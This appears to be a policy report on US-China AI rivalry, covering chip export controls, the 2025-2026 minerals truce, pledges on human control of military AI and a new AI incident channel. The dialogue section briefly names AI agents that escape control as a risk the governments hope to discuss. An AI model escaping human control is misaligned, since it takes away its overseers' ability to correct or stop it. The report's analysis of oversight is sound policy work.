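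The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Epoch AI's comparison with American models begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot show how large the gap would have been without them. The chips that Chinese companies rented, smuggled or bought as H800s and H20s may explain why the gap isn't larger. It is equally plausible that Chinese engineers have learned to do more with less computing power. If the new rule closes the overseas route, the gap should grow in 2027 under the first explanation and barely change under the second.

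#### A lead makes caution affordable

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this claim, and Gan's suggests that a lead in compute also gives inspectors more time to detect cheating. However, a lead only makes caution possible. If China keeps its present pace, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of delay before China catches up. The United States also has to want to use the lead for caution, and so far the government has used the time gained mainly to try to stay ahead.

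#### Controls give the United States leverage

In at least one clear case, the United States traded an export control for something it badly needed. In May 2025 BIS required licences for sales of chip-design software to China, and it dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies.

The licensed chip sales are a much worse example. The United States cannot get much in return for a product that the Chinese government is telling companies not to buy. It could probably get more for high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, but those would help China do without American chips, so trading them would also harm the United States most.

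Bargaining over export controls also weakens the case for allies to keep theirs. Former US officials told reporters that the United States had always refused to trade security controls for economic concessions. The Dutch and Japanese governments accepted lost sales because Washington told them the controls were necessary for security. They have less reason to keep doing so if Washington sells exceptions for its own companies.

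#### Controls speed up self-reliance

Critics of the export controls can cite CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, which quotes a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. A Chinese AI company that cannot count on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another local supplier. Its purchases fund the supplier's next design, and its engineers improve the supplier's software, which had made the local chips harder to use than Nvidia's.

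But Chinese companies can gain market share without making more chips. Suppose they make one million AI chips and import three million. If controls cut the imports to one million and domestic output stays the same, the Chinese share rises from 25% to 50%, but the country gets half as many chips as before. The TrendForce figure is therefore compatible with China becoming more independent and having less compute.

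China also wanted independence in chips long before the controls. Its 2014 national chip policy aimed to reach a world-class level in every part of the industry by 2030. According to CSIS, its capacity to make older kinds of chips, which the controls largely do not restrict, grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world total. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200, Beijing kept promoting domestic chips. The bans may by then have destroyed any trust in American supplies. Even so, lifting the controls now would probably not persuade China to give up its own chip industry, and it would give Chinese AI companies more compute in the meantime.

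Restrictions on finished chips create customers for Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for Huawei to supply them. The best argument for the H200 policy is that selling Nvidia chips to China while withholding the machines would draw customers away from Huawei and still hold back its production, but this works only if Chinese companies buy the Nvidia chips.

#### Controls confirm fears of containment

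Chinese officials can read several of the American motives for the controls in US government documents. The Congressional Research Service lists slowing China's development of competitive capabilities among the aims, alongside the military ones. Restrictions that cover a whole country inevitably affect hospitals and online shops as well as armies. BIS tried to narrow the latest rule by exempting recommendation systems, but a Chinese company that wants to train a general model for civilian customers still needs the US government's permission.

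The licensed sales make American intentions harder to interpret. If the H200 is a military risk, the United States should not be allowing its sale in exchange for a 25% cut of the proceeds. If it isn't, Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that the earlier ban was about commercial advantage. Trump's handling of ZTE and Huawei had already given them reason to question American motives.

These fears contributed to China's ban on mineral exports to the United States, which it imposed in December 2024 in response to wider chip controls, much as the security dilemma would predict. But the two governments have kept talking, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect.

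Present evidence supports restricting chipmaking machines more strongly than restricting chips. The machines are large, few and hard to use remotely, and China has no good substitute for the best of them. Chips are easier to smuggle and much easier to rent. The November rule will test whether BIS can control rented compute too. If it works, Moonshot's major releases should come a year or more apart instead of six months, which gives a rough measure of the rule's effect.

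## The minerals and tariff truce of 2025 and 2026

China's strongest response to American chip controls is its control over the supply of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. It tightened that control twice in 2025, and each time the United States negotiated within weeks. On 30 October 2025, in Busan, South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend their newest export restrictions and some of their tariffs, mostly for a year. They have since extended much of the deal to January 2027. The truce has prevented a return to the tariff war but does not limit AI.

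### China's hold on minerals

China produces 99% of the world's primary (unrefined) gallium, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Schnebele, 2026). The United States has produced none since 1987. Gallium is used in chips for defence equipment, telecoms and high-performance computers, and it has no effective substitute in many of its military uses. China also accounts for about 80% of natural graphite, a battery material, The Straits Times reported.

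China's position in rare earths is strongest in the later stages of production. It mines about 60% of the world's supply, processes about 90% and makes about 94% of the magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. The United States is the second-largest miner and exports more rare-earth concentrate than it imports. But *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) estimates that the country relied on imports for 67% of the refined compounds and metals it used in 2025.

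In 2025 the United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal and about $165 million of rare-earth compounds and metals. Even when magnets and finished wafers are included, China loses little revenue by refusing to sell these goods, but a buyer may have to stop a production line without them.

### How the restrictions escalated

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration announced new controls on chips and chipmaking machines. China responded the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which banned, "in principle", exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond, and tightened checks on graphite. A separate clause barred sales to the American military of any dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone in any country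 who passed Chinese supplies on to an American buyer.

The gallium ban did less damage than one might expect from China's market share. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to about 25 tonnes, even though the ban was in force until November. The average price rose by about 30%. Canada, Japan and Germany all sell gallium to the United States, and some of their metal may have originally come from China, which is hard for China to prevent while it still sells to US allies.

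China's next restrictions applied to every country. On 4 April 2025, it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages that threatened to stop production, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. Washington quickly negotiated a 90-day truce, which the two governments later extended to 10 November.

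Before the truce ran out, the United States greatly widened the reach of its Entity List. The list had covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through a separate subsidiary until American officials found and listed that one too. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the export restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Holdings are added together, so two listed owners with 25% each are enough. If a listed company owns half of one firm, and that firm owns half of another, the rule covers both.

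The rule required exporters to work out who owned their customers, and made them liable for mistakes even if they had acted in good faith. The bureau conceded that its public screening list would no longer show every restricted company. American officials saw the rule as closing a loophole, while Beijing saw it as restricting a large and uncertain number of Chinese companies at once.

Nine days later China announced controls that closely resembled the American ones. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require foreign companies to get a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. A motor worth $1,000 could need a permit because of $1 of Chinese dysprosium. The ministry also adopted its own 50% rule for subsidiaries and would generally refuse permits to foreign military users. It would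 review exports for making advanced chips, or for research on AI with potential military uses, case by case.

That last phrase could describe almost any large AI model. China was claiming some control over the hardware used by foreign AI laboratories, much as the United States already had over the hardware used by Chinese ones. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

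### What each side gave at Busan

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the main terms. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the end date for the mineral ban.

| Country | What it gave | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| China | Suspended the October 2025 controls on rare earths and related goods, worldwide | One year |
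| China | Suspended the December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States | Until 27 November 2026 |
| China | Suspended retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | No end date given |
| China | Promised to buy American soybeans | 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year until 2028 |
| China | Promised to end investigations of American chip companies and restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl | No end date given |
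| United States | Suspended the subsidiaries rule | One year |
| United States | Kept its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended, leaving a 10% rate in place | Until 10 November 2026 |
| United States | Cut its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10% | No end date given |
| United States | Suspended measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | One year |

The subsidiaries rule is the only American export control in the deal. Trump did not promise to relax the chip controls, and neither government accepted any limit on models or data centres.

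The White House also claimed that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, amounting to the "de facto removal" of every control imposed since 2023, but this overstated the change. As Johnston noted, the April 2025 controls stayed in force, and China gave general licences only to selected exporters. The ban on sales to the American military also remained. China therefore kept a working licence system, which it could slow down without an announcement.

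Shipments have been uneven. CSIS found that when China eased its restrictions in November 2025, its magnet exports to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier, but those to the United States were 11% lower. The United States received only 17 tonnes of yttrium, which protects jet engines from extreme heat, between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls. It received 20 tonnes in February 2026, still far below the 66 tonnes of January 2025.

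Total American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals rose by 169% in 2025, while their value fell slightly. Buyers got more of the cheap materials, so the total is a poor guide to the supply of the few that aircraft makers cannot easily replace.

### The truce in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China agreed to "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to a White House statement quoted in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels".

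At the Washington summit, the leaders extended the truce by two months and agreed to continue the Board of Trade, a joint body for selected trade issues, which the White House said had begun operating that week (Associated Press, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The board's main project is to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. On 28 September, both governments published lists of products, including American hair products and Chinese toys (Associated Press, *U.S. and China release reciprocal US$30B product lists for tariff cuts*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *US, China agree on $60 billion in tariff cuts on goods*, describes the goods as non-sensitive and also mentions farm products and medical devices.

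The board is likely to succeed at this partly because it avoids the hard cases and deals with goods such as toys, which neither government thinks will decide the AI race. The cuts may give companies in both countries a reason to lobby for calmer relations, but they do not cover chips or minerals.

The formal extensions followed in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the subsidiaries rule on hold until 10 January 2027. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October 2025 controls to the same date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended its suspension of export restrictions on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

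A week later the United States issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry said such practices "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry called them a departure from the consensus between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

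The accusation has little support in the White House's published list of the Busan terms, none of which forbids new chip controls. Xi may have understood the truce as a promise not to add major restrictions of any kind. Trump may even have told him so in private, but outsiders can't check that.

China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in place, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

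Chinese experts gave The Straits Times several reasons for this restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was being patient because American agencies have "different practices", and that it was waiting to see how much the rule hurt Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. And Trump had just lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang is a prominent supporter of chip sales to China, so this may have reassured Beijing about the president's own views.

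The next deadline is 10 January 2027, when the American suspension of the subsidiaries rule, the tariff relief and the pause on China's October controls all end. The mineral ban returns on 27 January unless China extends its suspension again. Trump and Xi plan to meet before then, at the G20 summit of large economies in Florida in mid-December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July, citing sources, that the United States was already treating the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting.

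Another extension would be the least surprising result, since both governments have described the present one as time to negotiate a longer deal. A US investigation of Chinese manufacturing overcapacity could complicate this by leading to more tariffs. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, expects the investigation to finish by the end of the year. People familiar with the plan say any new tariffs would not push the total above the level agreed with China.

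### Enforcement without inspectors

The truce has no inspectors or court, but it hardly needs them for the measures it names. A government cannot secretly restore a tariff or an export rule, because customs officers and companies have to follow it. The other government can retaliate by issuing a single notice. China responded to the US chip controls of December 2024 in one day, much sooner than the repeated game described earlier requires.

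Each country can also hurt the other by retaliating. American factories need Chinese magnets and metals, while Chinese factories need American customers and, for now, foreign chips and chipmaking machines. Neither government has to trust the other's intentions as long as it believes the other would lose too much by breaking the truce.

Quiet violations are harder to deal with. If yttrium shipments fall, the cause could be an order from Beijing, a slow licensing office or an American buyer that refuses to say who its customers are. Trade figures show the shortage but not its cause. The White House brought up shortages at two summits in 2026 but still extended the truce.

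The threat is also too large to use against every hostile step. Restoring the mineral ban over the November chip rule would have risked the return of the subsidiaries rule and higher tariffs, and China has evidently judged so far that the chip rule is not worth that risk. Mutual dependence therefore discourages a return to full economic conflict, but each government can still take smaller steps to slow the other's AI industry.

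It is hard to say how small those steps have to be. The United States has probably held back more than its public rules show. CSIS concluded that China's rare-earth controls have "repeatedly restrained" Washington's use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls, and after Busan the Trump administration also shelved penalties on some Chinese companies that officials considered security risks. But delaying a sanction does not slow a government's own AI development. The truce may even help both countries build AI faster, because American chip and equipment suppliers keep getting metals, and unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies can still buy many less advanced American goods.

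### Spending to end the dependence

The Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth mines, refineries and magnet factories, according to CSIS. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and became the company's largest shareholder. The department guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of strong magnets. The average market price in 2025 was $69, so the government is paying up to about 60% above market for a supplier outside China. The department also guaranteed buyers for ten years for all the magnets from the company's planned second factory.

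Results will take longer. American output of refined rare-earth compounds and metals doubled in 2025 to 8,900 tonnes, about a third of what the country used. CSIS expects new projects to meet a considerable share of military demand by the end of the decade, but is less sure about commercial supply, especially of the heavier rare earths that China restricted in April 2025. From 1 January 2027, American law will bar defence manufacturers from using Chinese rare-earth magnets. CSIS doubted they could meet that deadline. Gallium has received much less money than rare earths, including a $29.9 million award for a plant in Louisiana that will recover it from industrial waste.

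China is doing the same with chips by funding its own chipmakers and steering companies away from Nvidia. Both governments have good reason to do this, since neither wants the other to be able to shut down its factories. But each successful mine or chip plant also weakens the threat that keeps both sides to the truce.

The United States and China are unlikely to end their dependence on each other for magnets and chips at the same time. If the United States gets enough magnets from elsewhere first, a future president could tighten chip controls with much less fear of retaliation. If China learns to make advanced chips first, it could restrict mineral exports without worrying about losing foreign chips. In either case, the government that expects to lose its leverage may be tempted to use it early.

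### A stable truce or time to rearm?

The truce survived a major new chip restriction in November 2026, which supports the view that it stabilises relations. After the September summit, China said the extension would create space for further talks, according to AsiaOne's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the new working groups and crisis channels suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who meet regularly may settle some disputes before either president threatens the other. The summits also produced an AI dialogue, which would have been harder to arrange during a tariff war.

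The opposing view is that each government is using the truce to prepare for the next confrontation. Both leaders think time is on their side, according to *Trump and Xi Jinping head into Washington summit* (Madhani, 2026), but they cannot both be right. CSIS openly argues for ending dependence on China partly so that the United States can use its economic weapons more freely. Beijing restricted rare earths to Japan in 2026 to discourage it from supporting Taiwan, so American officials have grounds to expect the same treatment in a crisis.

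The two views are largely compatible. A truce can be stable because both sides need time to prepare for another trade conflict, and mines and chip factories take years to build. Another general embargo is therefore unlikely in the near future, but there is little reason to expect the truce to outlast the two sides' dependence on each other. The stabilising view would be stronger if the governments were using these years to agree on something that did not rely on minerals, such as limits that each could check. So far, the Board of Trade is working on tariffs for toys and farm goods, and the truce's terms have shortened from one year to two months.

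## Pledges to keep humans in charge of weapons

The United States and China have reached two understandings on keeping humans in charge of weapons. In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that pledge in writing. Two years later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions. This pledge covers far more than the one made in Lima, but the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's remarks on television. Companies notice at once if a government restores a tariff or refuses a mineral licence, but outsiders have no similar way to tell whether an army is letting a computer decide when to fire.

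### The Lima pledge

Biden and Xi issued no joint text, so each government described the meeting in its own words. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirmed a "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of other military uses of AI and to develop them "in a prudent and responsible manner".

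*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the nuclear sentence in nearly the same words but leaves out the one on other military uses. A few hours later the ministry published a second account, its spokesperson's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both sentences. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought China's reluctance might explain why the nuclear sentence came last in the main body of the first account.

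The Lima pledge is narrower than a policy the United States had already adopted on its own. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing that decision includes checking radar and satellite data for signs of an attack. The Lima pledge covers only the decision, so a government could let AI run its entire warning system without breaking the pledge, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

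Even this narrow pledge was hard to negotiate. In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed a global accord against letting AI authorise a nuclear strike without a human, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. American officials hoped for progress when Biden met Xi in California that November, but they did not even secure formal talks. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests China saw little to gain because the United States had already bound itself and was offering nothing new. A proposal can also look worse because a rival made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) similarly argued that Washington might seem to be coaxing China into a promise without giving up anything itself.

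Russia was another obstacle. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalled that Moscow had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China could not accept such language without departing from Russia's position. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported that an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make the pledge in May 2024. American and Chinese experts had meanwhile agreed on the principle in unofficial talks, according to Brookings (2025), a Washington research institute that helped run them.

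Sullivan wrote that the negotiation took more than a year, though a month later he told PBS in *Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026) that it took nearly a year. He was describing his own achievement, but the failure in California supports his claim that China took a lot of persuading.

Neither government announced a concession in return. Xi complained about American chip controls at the same meeting, and Biden defended them. Sullivan told reporters in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area. He also had no assurance that Trump would carry the pledge forward. The pledge was never a formal agreement, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce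 urgent AI risks* points out, so Trump had nothing to withdraw from.

### The Shenzhen pledge

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. Later in the interview he mentioned only major operations, saying no one should launch them "without a human being involved".

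When a drone picks out a truck and fires at it, that is a military decision, but hardly anyone would call it a major operation. Bessent's broad version would require a human to be involved in the attack, while his narrow version might not.

China's account contains neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should jointly guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons. Xinhua presented the remark as his own view, though it reported an action plan for stable relations as a joint decision. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" in Washington two months before the Shenzhen talks, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on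 human control of military SI* (2026), did not find the military pledge in any written statement released after the talks.

Xi may have agreed to the pledge privately and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a firmer promise. Bessent called the pledge one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to put it strongly. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

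The pledge does not seem to have softened the competition. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump also rejected worldwide rules for AI on the day of the meeting, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He could still want limits on weapons, but a detailed treaty looks unlikely for now.

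### Four kinds of human control

The experts in the unofficial talks soon found that they needed to define their terms. The American and Chinese teams wrote separate glossaries so that each could see what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that they had still not agreed on a common glossary by late 2025. The Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term their American counterparts did not use. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

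A pledge of human control could mean that a person starts an operation, approves each action, supervises a machine that acts by itself, or is merely able to stop it. These meanings give very different results in practice:

| What the human does | Nuclear launch | Missile defence with seconds to act | Target list from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the operation | A leader could switch on automatic retaliation in advance | An officer switches on automatic fire | A commander orders a campaign, and AI chooses what to hit |
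| Approves each action | No launch without a person's order at the time | Often too slow | One signature may cover hundreds of targets |
| Supervises | Missiles fly unless someone intervenes | An officer watches but may have no time to react | Strikes go ahead unless someone objects |
| Can stop it | Too late once a ballistic missile has left | May prevent a second mistaken shot, but not the first | Can end the campaign, but not undo a strike |

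For nuclear weapons, only human approval at the time of launch gives humans real control. A leader who switched on automatic retaliation during a crisis could claim to have made the human decision that the Lima pledge requires. But a computer would then determine whether an attack had happened, and a faulty sensor could start a war.

The same rule would be dangerous for a ship under attack. If a missile is 10 seconds away and an officer needs 15 seconds to read the screen and approve a shot, the missile will hit before the ship can fire. Navies already have defensive guns that can fire automatically once the crew switches them on. Bessent's broad version of the Shenzhen pledge would forbid these guns from firing automatically if "involved" means approving every shot. His narrow version would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. But an automatic system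 that shot down an airliner by mistake could start a major conflict, so officials cannot always tell in advance which decisions are major.

Target lists are the hardest case for these pledges, because a person can approve every strike and still have little control. The South China Morning Post reported that the American military used Maven, a system made by Palantir, to analyse data from many sources and recommend operations in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

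One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers working round the clock could have spent more than 14 minutes on each target, and planners may have prepared many targets well before the war. The number of strikes therefore does not show that anyone approved targets in bulk without checking them, though it illustrates how little time a small team would have if AI kept adding to the list.

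One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek cited reports in which American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is unclear whether Maven contributed. Maven reportedly used a model from Amodei's company at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision. If so, the strike would have met even the strictest reading of the Shenzhen pledge.

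In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) raised the same problem for nuclear weapons. Officers may trust a system too much and accept its errors, or trust it too little and ignore a real warning. Saltini and Pan argued that a promise to keep a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. They wanted governments to set a limit on the chance of an accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year, and estimate whether their systems meet it.

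The estimate multiplies the yearly rate of errors by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose AI produces a serious false warning once every ten years on average, other sensors miss the error one time in 1,000, and officers miss it one time in 100. The risk of an accidental launch is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million a year, which is ten times the limit. If the officers come to trust the AI so much that they miss half of its errors, the risk rises fiftyfold, to one in 20,000, even though a human still makes the final decision.

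These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Saltini and Pan accepted that governments might be unable to estimate the risk with any confidence. A rival would also find a numerical limit at least as hard to check as a promise of human control, because it would need to know how the other side's whole command system works. The calculation is more useful to a government that wants to find weak points in its own system.

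### Wider efforts on military AI

The United States has also tried to get many countries to accept common principles. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding, asks governments to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. By May 2026, 54 other countries supported it, not including China, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article by two researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank.

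The first version, from February 2023, included a clause on human control over nuclear decisions. American officials removed that clause in November because several governments wanted more discussion and might otherwise have refused to sign. As Lawfare noted, China was not the only country with doubts about it. The United States then pursued the clause separately with China.

A series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain has lost its most important supporters, the United States and China. Both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

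China's refusal in Seoul is hard to reconcile with its agreement in Lima two months later. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he replied only that the two countries had an agreement they had lacked a year before. The difference may partly lie in the wording. The Seoul document, much like the American policy of 2022, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, whereas the Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may also have preferred to deal with the United States directly, as an equal, rather than join other countries in endorsing a text that Washington favoured.

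### The value of a promise nobody can check

Neither government can confirm that the other is keeping the Lima pledge. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) points out that both still disclose little about how they use AI in nuclear command. Sullivan contrasted AI with missiles, which inspectors can count. An inspector might see an officer at a control desk in the morning, but engineers could change the software that night so the system no longer waited for the officer. The threat of retaliation does little to deter such cheating, because the other government might not find out until the missiles were in the air.

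A promise can still hold if neither side wants to break it. Leaders have a strong reason of their own not to let a computer start a nuclear war, since they would lose control over whether their country survives. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends self-imposed limits because international ones are hard to verify. Fear is the main source of temptation, since a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders may want a system that retaliates without them. If each side thinks the other is building such a system, both have more reason to build one, as in the stag hunt, so a credible statement of restraint could help.

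This argument is much weaker for the Shenzhen pledge. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, particularly in a battle between large numbers of drones. Each side would therefore gain by cheating even if it trusted the other, so the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The Shenzhen pledge covers the weapons that governments are most tempted to automate, and it also has the vaguest wording of the pledges.

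Critics of talks on military AI worry that any agreement would restrain the United States more than China. CNAS concedes that China has a poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but replies that talks could still help each side tell an accident from an attack. Its researchers ask, for example, what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target, or if one country's autonomous ship hits another's. Officials could agree on answers without revealing how their weapons work, and the incident channel the two governments have since announced might let them use those answers in an emergency.

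A written pledge gives such talks a starting point. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chinese analysts told the South China Morning Post that the two sides might discuss the Lima understanding in more detail. People in both countries were still referring to Biden's sentence 16 months after he left office, though Trump had never promised to keep it. Officials could now ask each other whether the sentence covers warning systems or automatic retaliation, whereas after Shenzhen they would first have to agree on what their presidents had said.

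## The US-China AI dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both are confidence-building measures, so they don't limit what either government can build. The channel has the clearer purpose. AI agents that break into a foreign network can look like the work of spies, and a quick message might convince the victim's government that nobody ordered the attack. But nearly two months after the agreement, neither government had said which incidents it would report or who would answer a message.

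### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) said the visit helped move the subject into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought China had a real incentive to support common practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, but also expected Beijing to speed up its work on AI agents because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

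The US proposed the channel on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea. Bessent, however, told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says US and China Will Hold AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen*. He hoped they could agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attackers who do not work for any government.

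Trump was much less enthusiastic in public. According to Roytburg, he wrote on 24 September, before meeting Xi, that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Late the next day, the White House published an agreement that included both the dialogue and the channel.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release. He also wanted to discuss ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither subject, so China may not have agreed to discuss them.

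It is unclear whether officials held the exchange that was due in November. The governments had not announced a date for it as of the 17th, one day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, where Bessent reported the military pledge, but engineers would still need to meet to discuss how to test a model. It is also unclear whether the incident channel works yet, because Bessent said in his speech that the two countries were still setting it up.

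### One agreement in two texts

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American account, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
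| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

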